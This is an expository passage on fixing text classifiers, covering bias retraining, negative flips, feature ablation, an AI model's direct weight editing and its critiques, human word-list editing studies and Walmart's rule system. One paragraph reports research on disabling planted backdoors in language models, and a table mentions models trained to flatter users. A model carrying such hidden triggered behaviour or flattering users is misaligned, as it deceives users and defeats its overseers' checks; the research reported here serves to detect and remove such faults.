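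The most common repair is to retrain the model with more examples of what it gets wrong. Dixon, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), did this with a classifier that scored comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity. The classifier rated harmless sentences as toxic if they contained words such as "gay". It had learned this from its training data, where "gay" occurred in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, mostly because people were using it as an insult.

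Dixon and colleagues added a few thousand harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented words, choosing them so that each word was about as common in toxic comments as in comments generally. They tested the old and new models on template sentences, some friendly and some abusive, that differed only in the identity word. For each identity word *t*, they compared the false-alarm rate on sentences containing it, *FPRₜ*, with the overall rate, *FPR*, and added up the differences:

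*Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|*

The total false-alarm gap fell from about 74 to 53 percentage points, so more than two thirds of it remained. The total gap in misses fell from about 37 to 31 points. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce the false-alarm gap, so the improvement came from the choice of examples.

The same team later moved from templates to real comments. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed measures that don't depend on a threshold, so a developer can't improve them by moving it. One is the chance that a harmless comment mentioning a group scores lower than a toxic comment that doesn't mention it.

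Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues found in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019) that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. One of their repairs, "blindness", replaces every identity word on a list with the same placeholder before the model processes the text, so the two sentences become identical and must get the same score. Few repairs to a neural network offer such a guarantee, but it covers only the listed words, and the model loses the information about which group a comment attacks. Another repair keeps the words and penalises the model during training whenever swapping one identity word for another changes the score. Both repairs reduced these score differences without making the classifier less accurate.

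For the alert, the company could add a few hundred server messages labelled "not a complaint". On their own, these might teach the network that any mention of a fault is harmless, so the company should also add complaints with similar wording, such as "Critical fault, unit broken".

### Right answers that retraining turns wrong

An edit to one entry of a word list leaves every text without that entry alone. Retraining can change the label of any text. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied image classifiers and gave the name "negative flip" to a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If *N* is the number of test cases, then

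*change in accuracy = (corrected cases − negative flips) ÷ N*

Suppose that retraining raises the network's accuracy on 10,000 messages from 90% to 92%. That is a net gain of 200 correct labels, but the new model may have corrected 500 labels and introduced 300 new errors. The corrections don't help a customer whose complaint used to reach the right person and now doesn't.

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) found such flips throughout a standard collection of English language tasks. They reduced the flips by training the new model to imitate the old one as well as to fit the labels, and by averaging several models. Replacing the language model underneath a classifier also causes negative flips. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) studied updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2, and found that similar imitation training cut these flips by at most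 40%.

After retraining the model, the company can read the stored messages whose labels changed, just as it can after editing a word list. But it can't predict which kinds of future messages the retraining will affect.

### Switching off internal features

Retraining needs new examples, which aren't always available. *FIND: Human-in-the-Loop Debugging Deep Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) introduced a method, FIND, that lets people remove part of what a network has learned. It works on a fairly simple network whose last hidden layer contains a few dozen features, each of which responds to certain short phrases. FIND shows each feature as a word cloud of the text that activates it. If people judge the words irrelevant to the task, FIND sets that feature's outgoing weights to zero and retrains the final layer. Crowd workers used this method to improve classifiers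 that had been trained on biased data or on texts unlike those in the test.

In larger networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a word cloud for it would make little sense. Researchers try to solve this problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large set. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes SHIFT, a method that uses such features.

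They deliberately built a bad classifier. It had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then found the 67 features with the most influence on its decisions, read examples of text that activated each one, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. They switched those 55 off. The test biographies had equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

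| Classifier | Right about profession | Answer matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| With 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| The same, retrained briefly | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% |

By the last step, the repaired classifier was as good as one trained on balanced data, although Marks and colleagues hadn't used any. But the experiment favoured the method because the network was tiny by current standards, the bias was as strong as it could be, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

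Later tests were less encouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues built classifiers from such features for 113 datasets, including some with few examples, wrong labels or misleading patterns. They found no consistent advantage over simple methods that use the network's internal state directly. In AxBench, another 2025 comparison, prompting and fine-tuning changed a language model's behaviour more effectively than these features. Gao and colleagues also tried features from sparse autoencoders in place of vocabulary words. Average fidelity on four tasks was 91.7% with these features, 89.9% with their own method and 90.8% with a simpler way of reading out words, a small gain that is hard to justify if it requires training another network first.

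Disabling a behaviour also requires finding what to switch off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable backdoors in 16 language models. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. They pushed the models' internal states along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect backdoored behaviour. This worked no better than using random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger itself worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The company with the misclassified alert is in a better position because it has an example of the error. However, *Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers, so the company's repair may do harm that the usual test doesn't measure.

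### Editing the weights directly

In November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported that a language model could repair a neural network by changing its weights, with no training at all. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a series of networks to read, repair or write. The post spread widely, and several researchers soon objected to how it presented the results. Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, listed what Astra was allowed to do in each experiment in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (2026). Some of the experiments were:

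| Task | Weights in the network | Could run Python? | Could run the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 right |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | 172,000 | No | No, but saw one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Spot the flattering version of a language model | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, seeing which words the model attends to | 270 million | Yes | In part | 3 of 3 right |
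| Improve Qwen3.5 at mathematics | 800 million | Yes | Yes, 50 times | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Yes | Yes, 50 times | Failed |

Honnibal objects that the post's summary conflates two different methods. Astra read raw numbers without tools only in the small networks. For the language models, it wrote programs, as a human engineer would. The objection seems right, and it matters here because a text classifier of the kind Gao and colleagues studied is the size of the Qwen model.

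The Qwen result is still a good example of a repair. The model scored only 7.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, mainly because it got stuck in loops. On 93% of the problems, it was still repeating itself when it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one text showing productive reasoning and another showing the same reasoning stuck in a loop. It averaged the model's internal states over the productive texts and over the looping texts, then took the difference between the two averages and scaled it to length 1. The result, a list of 1,024 numbers called *u*, is the direction in which the state moves when the model loops.

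The internal state is a running total to which every layer adds something. Part of what a layer adds is a weighted sum of fixed columns of numbers, *wⱼ*, and *u·wⱼ* measures how far column *j* pushes towards looping. Astra changed the columns by this rule:

*wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u*

If *u·wⱼ* is 0.2, setting *α* to 1 makes it 0, so the column stops contributing to loops. Setting *α* to 6 makes it 0.2 − 6 × 0.2 = −1, so the column counteracts them. The original model got about 9% of practice problems right. Changing every column in two layers with *α* = 1 raised this to 33%, while the same edit with a random direction gave 12.5%. In the final edit, Astra used *α* = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping. This changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model.

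| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The edit stopped Qwen from looping but didn't add mathematical skill. Gemma 3, which rarely loops, went from 6.8% to at most 7.7% after the same treatment. The loops were also a known fault, and switching off the model's long "thinking" mode is a much easier remedy. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with that mode off, which is how Qwen ships it.

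*'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that finding the edit took 158 turns of conversation, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including nearly five hours waiting for a service to come back. Barry noticed that Astra had spent about eight of those hours choosing columns and amounts by trial and error, a task that a standard optimisation method can do in minutes.

The edit adds some multiple of *u* to the internal state at each token *t*. The multiple is *v·hₜ*, where *hₜ* lists how active each column is and *v* lists how much the edit changes each column. Barry collected tokens from the model's own answers and looked for the smallest *v*, measured by *Σⱼ|vⱼ|*, that meets two conditions:

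- *v·hₜ ≤ −δ* for tokens inside a loop, so that the edit pushes them firmly away from looping.
- *|v·hₜ| ≤ ε* for tokens in productive reasoning, so that the edit barely affects them.

No *v* met every condition, so the method allowed violations but penalized them. Barry's edit changed 16,291 weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500. Astra's edit changed about 130,000 weights and scored 50.9% in the same tests. When Barry also replaced Astra's eight texts with a simple program for detecting repetition, so that no language model was involved, the score was 47.8%.

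Editing a word list has no effect on unrelated texts, and the second condition is meant to give a neural network the same property. Barry's edit is designed to change productive reasoning by no more than *ε*, but this limit applies only to the sampled tokens, so there is no guarantee for other texts.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction. They also point out that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. However, they credit Astra for using short invented texts, which produced a much more effective direction than the model's real answers did.

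Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorts the experiments by the strength of their evidence. The repairs to Qwen and the car rest on many test cases, and the MIT team released complete logs, which a Hugging Face engineer used to rebuild the edited model. The claims about reading networks rest on three or four correct answers each. Guessing would identify the flattering model in all three pairs one time in eight. Maier also notes that each test limit was tried only once and that more testing didn't always help. The IFEval score was 49.0% with 10 tests and 39.9% with 25. A company that repaired its classifier this way might get a worse result the second time.

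None of these experiments repaired a text classifier. The company could try the same method by writing pairs of server alerts and real complaints and looking for a direction that separates them. The failure with Gemma suggests that if the network has never learned to tell the two apart, there may be no useful direction to find, and the network will need new examples.

### A network written by hand

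A language model can also write a small network from scratch. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 write code that sets all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The rules forbade fitting the weights to data. After each of 50 attempts, Claude saw the network's results on 10,000 training images and which digits it had confused.

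Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy on test images that Claude never saw. The best run started at 71% with detectors for lines at four angles and a hand-drawn template for each digit. Claude later added detectors for corners and for the loops in digits such as 8, and used 22 of its 50 steps to measure how well the parts were working. Ordinary training eventually does clearly better with a network of this size, but after its first 50 steps it reaches only about the same accuracy.

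These networks are closer to CONSTRUE's handwritten rules than to most neural networks, because their author can state the purpose of each part. Someone who wanted to fix a confusion between 8 and 3 could start with the loop detector. But the purposes are recorded in Claude's code and notes, so someone with only the 5,994 numbers would find them as hard to read as those of any other network.

### What "opaque" means if an AI can read the weights

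Astra, an AI, looked at 17,253 numbers and said with 99% confidence that the network played Breakout, a paddle-and-ball video game. If an AI can read such numbers, it may be able to understand networks that are opaque to people.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a skilled person could have named the games too. The network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each input corresponded to a square of the game's grid. Three lines of Python turn the first layer into a picture in which Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom. Plotting the layer therefore lets a person see something they couldn't read from a printout, which suggests that a network's opacity depends partly on the tools used to examine it.

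The reading does not require a leading model either. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same puzzles to a free model on a laptop. It correctly named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man, taking between 46 and 65 minutes for each, and was still working on the fourth game when the post was published. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the raw colour values of a picture as one long row of numbers, without the picture's width. Astra correctly guessed, without using any program, that they showed the jack of spades.

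Correcting a classifier, though, requires more than knowing what the network does. The company already knows that its network looks for complaints, but it also needs to know why the network classifies a particular alert as a complaint and how a given change would affect other messages. Astra did much worse on questions of this kind when it had only the weights. It failed in all four attempts to tell which of two language models had been trained to flatter, and it needed repeated test runs to repair Qwen.

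A person who reads the complaint list knows why a message scored 5, but a person who has an AI read a network must rely on the AI's explanation. Willison describes the laptop model's reasoning as "almost incomprehensible". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate a network's internal states into ordinary English. The translations helped Anthropic find problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But the training rewards a translation only if a second model can reconstruct the internal state from it, and does not directly require the English to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods.

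The company can likewise treat an AI's explanation of the backup alert as a hypothesis. If the AI reports that the network reacts to any mention of a failure, then the network should classify "Backup failed at 02:14" as a complaint, but not "Backup completed at 02:14". Anyone can test this by sending the network both messages.

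## How well people edit classifiers

In several experiments, researchers let people change the words a text classifier used and then measured how well it worked. The edits helped in one experiment and made no measurable difference in another. In a third, people got worse results with editing than without it.

### Sorting hockey from baseball

The best evidence for editing comes from EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages into two folders. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, gave it to 77 people with little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to make it sort messages about hockey and baseball as accurately as possible. The classifier started with five labelled messages per folder, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled.

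All participants could label messages by putting them in the right folder, and 37 of them could do only that. The other 40 also saw which words had led to each decision, and could add words, remove words, and drag a bar to change how much a word counted.

The bars work by adding imaginary evidence. EluciDebug estimates the probability of word *w* in folder *c* as

*P(w | c) = (p + F) ÷ T*

where *F* is how often the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages, *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences (normally 1), and *T* is the total of *p* + *F* over all the words the classifier uses. Suppose that *T* is 50 for each folder and "goalie" has not yet occurred in either. Its probability is 1 ÷ 50 in both, so the word makes no difference. If someone drags the hockey bar up until *p* is 5, the probability for hockey becomes 5 ÷ 54, and each "goalie" in a message multiplies the odds of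 hockey by about 4.6.

Because *T* has risen from 50 to 54, the edit also makes every other word slightly less likely in hockey messages. For a message with three other listed words and no "goalie", the odds of hockey would fall by about a fifth. In a weighted list, by contrast, editing an entry never affects texts that don't contain it. EluciDebug did mark every message whose predicted folder had just changed, and participants could undo any edit to the words.

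| Average per participant | Could edit words | Could only label |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with a short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word, from labels alone | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

On average, the editors removed 7 of the program's 10 starting words and added about 34 of their own. Their classifiers were better than the other group's, and each of their actions raised F1 about twice as much.

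Kulesza and colleagues then rebuilt all the classifiers to use every word in the labelled messages. The people who had only labelled now had better classifiers than the editors, because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. The editors' rebuilt classifiers used their 47 labels but none of their word changes, and scored 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 the editors had reached by choosing words. The edits made up for the shortness of the word list, but a classifier using every word did about as well without them, which weakens the case for editing. The edits may still be worth making for someone who wants a list short enough to read.

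The editors also understood the classifier better. In the test, participants had to explain why a classifier would put a message in one folder or the other. About three quarters of the difference between the groups' scores came from questions about words that have nothing to do with the topic but happened to be in the training messages. The editors scored 6.8 out of 8 on these questions, and the others 2.8. However, the editors' test included a chart of the words the classifier used, like the one in the program, and the other group's didn't, so some of the gap may come from editors looking up the answers. Few people in either group realised that the number of messages in each folder also affected the decision, although the editors' screen had explained it.

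Participants who understood the classifier better tended to have a higher F1, but the correlation was only 0.28. The editors reported no more effort than the others and rated the program as more helpful.

### Deleting words that were useful

In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007), Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues expected a similar benefit for people reading the news. Their website, YourNews, ranked articles by how closely they matched a profile of the 100 most important words from articles the person had already read. In one version, readers could see the profile, delete words with a click and add new ones, and the ranking changed immediately.

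Ten graduate students used the site to collect articles for two reports, one on school shootings and one on contaminated food. Each student had the editable profile for one topic and a hidden profile for the other. With the editable profile, 75% of the articles they collected were relevant, against 87% with the hidden one. They also covered fewer of the main events with the editable profile, 60% against 75% for food and 71% against 78% for schools.

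Students who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. One student deleted 15 words and added 1, and on average 30% of that student's top 20 articles were relevant. The figures were 94% and 100% for two students on the same topic who changed nothing. This pattern is weak evidence that the edits made the recommendations worse, because there were only five students per topic and people with poor recommendations have more reason to edit. The student who deleted 15 words already had poor recommendations at the start of the second session, which these figures cover. Ahn and colleagues also suspect that some students were trying to remove stories they had already read. The scoring counted those stories as relevant, so a sensible edit could have lowered the score.

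An earlier study by Waern found that editing improved poor profiles and harmed good ones, but participants had to wait for the next batch of news to see the effect of their changes. Ahn and colleagues hoped that immediate updates would let people learn from their mistakes. When this didn't happen, they concluded that the students probably couldn't tell a good ranking from a bad one. The students rated the editable version slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance.

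In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) gave an explicit measure of success to 25 researchers and students who had taken a machine-learning course or built a model. Each participant worked on a film-review classifier that was trained on 400 reviews and used about 6,460 terms (words and short phrases). The program showed them the 56 most informative terms one at a time, each with ten examples and the classifier's F1 on 100 other reviews with and without that term. If a participant judged a term irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the classifier.

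On average, participants removed 28 of the 56 in about 17 minutes. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 separate test reviews. The experiment shows that the edits didn't help, but the fall could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that they did harm. The apparent gain, which amounts to roughly four reviews, came from making the 56 decisions with the same 100 reviews on the screen.

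Participants' decisions depended about three times as much on how strongly positive or negative a word sounds as on the change in F1 they were shown. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues showed invented scores to 100 crowd workers, who decided in much the same way.

A word's connotations can mislead an editor. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of "problems", which indicates a positive product review, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. An editor who saw it with a positive weight would probably think it was a mistake and delete it.

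### Fifteen minutes to build a filter

Building a classifier from nothing calls for different skills, because the person has to describe what they want. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared three ways of doing this. They asked 37 people who couldn't program, mostly undergraduates, to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel and wanted to remove unwelcome comments from videos about gun control. Each participant first labelled 100 comments according to their own taste, and these served as the test. They then spent 15 minutes with each of these systems, in random order:

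- **Labelling:** participants marked comments "keep" or "remove", and the program chose the comments it was least sure about for them to label next.
- **Rules:** they wrote lists of words and phrases, which they could combine ("an insult and a political party") and give exceptions.
- **Prompts:** they described unwanted comments in plain English, with examples if they liked, and a version of GPT-4 applied the description.

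The table gives the average differences at the end. An asterisk marks those that are unlikely to be chance.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Prompts minus labelling | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Rules minus labelling | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompts were also the fastest, reaching 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average. But the clock stopped while the computer was working, which helped prompts because GPT-4 had to reread the comments whenever a participant changed a description.

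The advantage of prompts over rules depends heavily on the measure. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 test comments, so an extra 0.232 of recall means that prompts caught about eight more of them than rules did. Accuracy was practically identical, so prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that participants wanted to keep. Prompts would have been much better for someone who mainly wants to avoid abuse, but no better for someone who minds both mistakes equally.

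The rules were still improving when time ran out. Prompts led rules by 0.155 F1 after five minutes, 0.133 after ten and 0.105 at the end. The rules improved mostly in recall, as participants thought of more words. The rules' precision fell during the first five minutes and then stayed flat.

In every system, people had trouble making their filter more precise. With rules and prompts, they usually extended the filter to new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing what they had already written, which many found harder. The rule system showed exactly which phrase had triggered a removal. This was enough to fix a missing spelling, but it didn't help when the same word was abusive in one comment and harmless in another. One participant who wanted to remove attacks on organisations wrote a list of attacks and a list of organisations, but the rule couldn't distinguish comments that attacked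 an organisation from others that contained terms from both lists.

People who wrote prompts often couldn't work out what had gone wrong. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best" for no reason visible in the prompt. Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still let it through. Several participants struggled to make GPT-4 distinguish mild insults from serious ones, or threats from ordinary uses of "shoot" and "kill". Some gave up on general descriptions and wrote prompts that were practically word lists, hoping the model would catch misspellings without generalising further.

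The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and a current model would probably misread fewer of these prompts. Part of the difficulty is likely to remain, though, because a better model can't supply a distinction that the person hasn't managed to put into words.

When Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the three systems for real use, no system was a clear winner. People who had a vague sense of what they disliked found labelling easiest, and labelling was also the least frustrating and least demanding overall. Rules suited people who wanted to avoid a specific subject, such as news of a particular bombing. Prompts suited broad preferences that people could state clearly. Participants also had to read the least unpleasant material when using prompts, looking at 53 comments on average, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labelling.

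### Noticing that something is wrong

People have to notice a mistake before they can fix it, and seeing how a model works can make mistakes harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan ran experiments with a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum, like a word list, but it didn't classify text and nobody edited it, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about word lists. Participants saw the model's price estimate for each apartment and then gave their own. Some also saw the model's weights.

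The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's estimates for them were far too high. Participants who saw the weights corrected these estimates less than those who didn't. In a later experiment, the researchers added an on-screen note that such apartments were unusual, and the difference nearly disappeared. This suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before.

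Reviewers checking a word list could easily copy this last arrangement by labelling each message before seeing the list's label and the contribution of each entry. They also have an advantage over the participants, since far more people can recognise a complaint than can price an apartment in Manhattan.

### What makes an edit likely to help

The three experiments on editing existing classifiers differed in several ways at once:

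| Study | Starting point | Typical edits | What editors saw afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | 10 labelled messages, 10 words | Adding about 34 words | Which messages had moved, and how many labelled ones were right | Better than labelling, with a short list |
| Ahn and colleagues | 100 words from articles the person had read | Adding or deleting a few words | A new ranking | Worse than no editing |
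| Wu and colleagues | 400 labelled reviews, about 6,460 entries | Deleting 28 words | F1 on the same 100 reviews | No measurable change |

Much of the difference probably comes from how much each classifier had already learned. EluciDebug had only ten labelled messages and was unlikely to have learned that "goalie" indicates hockey, so a person who typed the word in added new information. Wu and colleagues' classifier had already selected its most informative words from 400 reviews, and participants could only remove them.

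Wu and colleagues tested this with 97,200 simulated runs, using rules that imitated their participants' decisions. On average, edits helped when the program had 500 labelled texts, made no clear difference with 1,000, and did harm with 5,000. The effects were small, and extra labelled texts improved the classifiers much more than any edits did. Waern similarly found that editing helped poor profiles and harmed good ones.

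A sensible addition to a handwritten complaint list with five entries has a good chance of improving it, because the list wasn't fitted to data. Deleting an odd-looking word from a large learned table is more likely to leave the classifier no better, or to make it worse.

Showing people the effect of an edit only partly helps them judge it. YourNews updated its ranking immediately, but nothing on the screen showed which articles were relevant, so readers had to judge the new ranking by eye. Wu and colleagues' participants saw a score based on correct labels, but it came from the same 100 reviews every time. Wu and colleagues criticise EluciDebug for having no separate texts on which to check edits. Listing the messages whose labels change is therefore not enough, because someone still has to decide which of the new labels are right.

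Feedback can even lead an editor to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the editor raises the weight of "Toronto" because the screen shows that it occurred in three of the five hockey messages. The program had already counted those messages when it set the weight. The edit is useful only if the editor knows something else about Toronto, for instance that hockey fans mention it more often than baseball fans do.

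The number of entries probably matters too, though none of the text experiments varied it separately. EluciDebug's users ended up with about 36 words, few enough to consider together. Wu and colleagues' participants saw fewer than 1% of their classifier's entries and could not tell which phrases would take over from a word they deleted. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw a model with all eight of its weights did worst at predicting its output and at estimating prices. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing their results, so it needs confirming.

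Knowing about machine learning didn't help much. Wu and colleagues' trained participants were more consistent than the crowd workers, but they relied on the same cues and didn't improve their classifiers. Knowledge of the subject may matter more. The hospital experts who maintained thousands of ripple-down rules knew how to interpret laboratory results, and each of their corrections started from a case they could judge. Ahn and colleagues think their students may have done worse on contaminated food because they knew too little about it to tell which keywords were relevant.

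### Approving a language model's suggestions

In two of Wang and colleagues' systems, a language model proposed edits that participants could accept or reject. In the rule system, it suggested phrases similar to those already on the list, and in the prompt system, it offered to reword the participant's description. Such help should suit people because they recognise relevant words much more easily than they recall them.

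Even with the suggestions, the rules still had much lower recall than the prompts. One reason is that people sometimes thought of a word but left it out because it also occurs in harmless comments, a problem that more suggestions don't solve.

Approving a suggested word is also much like the task that Wu and colleagues set, in which people judged words mainly by how they sounded. If a model suggests adding "problem" and "return" to the complaint list, both sound right. But "problem" also matches "No problem, thanks for the quick reply", and "return" matches "I return to the office on Monday". An approver who looks only at the words will probably accept both, but reading twenty messages that each word would newly flag will show how often it is wrong. The approver should also look at messages outside the category being repaired, because a change can affect other categories, as three sentences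 of feedback did in RuleChef.

Wang and colleagues suggest having people pick out and label a few difficult comments while the language model keeps revising the prompt to fit them. A loop like RuleChef's could revise a word list in the same way. People would then judge messages instead of words, which participants in the study found less demanding than writing rules or prompts.

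## Keeping lists and models working over time

The people in these experiments worked on a classifier briefly and then never saw it again. A company that sorts customers' messages has to keep its classifier working for years, while its products, its staff and its customers' vocabulary change. This table compares the upkeep of a word list, a learned model that the company runs itself, and a hosted model, which runs on a supplier's computers:

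| | Word list | Learned model, run in-house | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Someone who knows the subject | People who label texts, and a developer | Mostly the supplier |
| How decay shows | Entries match the wrong texts, or nothing | Accuracy falls without a visible cause | The same, or scores shift after an update |
| What a correction costs | Minutes to edit an entry, plus testing | New labels, retraining and testing | A new prompt or threshold, plus testing |
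| If staff leave | The entries remain, but the reasons for them may be lost | Someone else must be able to retrain it | Little changes |
| If a supplier changes its product | Nothing changes | Nothing changes, if the company has its own copy | Results may change, or the service may end |

### Why word lists decay

An entry can start giving wrong results even if nobody has edited it, as the SpamAssassin date rule did in 2010. The usual cause is a change in what people write. If the company starts selling wireless earphones, customers will complain that a pair "won't connect", and none of the five entries on the complaint list matches those words.

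The meaning of an old entry can also change. Suppose the company adds "Ask about our refund promise" to the bottom of its emails. Customers often quote the previous email when they reply, so "refund" now adds a point to those replies, whatever they are about. "Do you sell parts for a broken case?" used to score 2 and pass. With the quoted line it scores 3, and the list flags it.

Some writers who notice that a filter removes certain words deliberately change the spelling or use substitutes, and the filter's owner then adds the new versions. One woman interviewed for *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of abuse aimed at disabled people, was "constantly updating" her filters with variations of one phrase.

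Overlaps are harder to notice as they build up. If two editors add "broken" and "arrived broken" in different years, a message with the longer phrase counts twice on a list that adds up matches. On a flat list, deleting the longer phrase changes no labels.

Counting each entry's matches every month will reveal some of this decay. An editor who saw a jump in the count for "refund" would find the quoted line within minutes, and an entry that no longer matches anything may be ready to delete. But these counts can't reveal a phrase that is missing from the list, such as "won't connect", so someone also has to keep reading random samples of unflagged messages.

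### Walmart's 20,459 rules

One of the fullest accounts of this work describes Chimera, a system WalmartLabs built to sort the products on Walmart's website into more than 5,000 types, such as "area rugs" and "rings". Thousands of suppliers kept sending in new products, and often a product's title was the only useful description.

Chimera, Walmart's product classifier, began with learned classifiers alone. *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) reports that these didn't reach the 92% precision Walmart required, so the team added rules. Most were simple regular expressions that analysts could write without programming skills. For example, `rings? → rings` assigns the type "rings" to any product title that contains "ring" or "rings". Other rules forbid a type instead of assigning one. With the rules, precision stayed at 92–93% over more than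 16 million products. The paper doesn't give the precision of the learned classifiers alone, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

By March 2014, Chimera had 20,459 rules, of which 15,058 assigned a type and 5,401 forbade one. An analyst could write 30 to 50 simple rules a day, so writing that many would take one person roughly 400 to 700 days. *Chimera* (2016), a summary of the engineers' original 2014 paper, reports that an analyst could label about 100 products a day. At that rate, labelling 200 training examples for each of 5,000 types would take 10,000 days. Outsourcing the labelling would have cost about $770,000.

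The team had 852,000 labelled products, partly because the rules helped produce them. For example, an analyst would apply a rule for motor oil, remove the wrong results and add the rest to the training data. Even so, about 30% of the product types had too few examples to train a model, and rules handled most of the products in those types.

Staffing was another reason for using rules. The team typically had one or two developers and two or three analysts. Managers often moved the developers to other projects once the system was stable, so the analysts were usually the first to deal with errors. They couldn't repair a learned model, but they could write rules to override its output. For instance, when the classifiers kept labelling pendants as necklaces, an analyst could add `pendant → NOT necklace`. Analysts could also switch off a faulty rule with little effect on the rest of the system.

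Testing the rules was harder than writing them. The team considered three methods:

- **One set of labelled products for all the rules.** This works for common products but not for rare ones. If a rule for Christmas trees matches 20 products in 16 million, a random set of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none of them.
- **A separate sample for each rule.** Checking 20 products per rule would require about 409,000 judgements. Rules that match the same products can share a sample, but rules for rare products seldom overlap.
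- **One sample for a whole group of rules.** This is affordable, but a bad rule can hide among good ones.

In daily use, the team checked the output of the whole system. Crowd workers judged a sample of each batch, and analysts examined the products marked as misclassified, then wrote rules or corrected labels. If the sample's precision was too low, the team then reran the batch. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues also propose spending the testing budget on the rules that match the most products, and alerting an analyst when an untested rule starts to match many more.

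The team had no systematic way to retire rules. Some became obsolete when Walmart changed its categories. When it split "pants" into "work pants" and "jeans", every rule for "pants" needed replacing. Others were redundant from the start, such as `denim.*jeans? → jeans`, which matches only what `jeans? → jeans` already matches. Merging overlapping rules would shorten the list but wouldn't always make it easier to maintain, because when a merged rule makes a mistake, an analyst has to work out which part is responsible.

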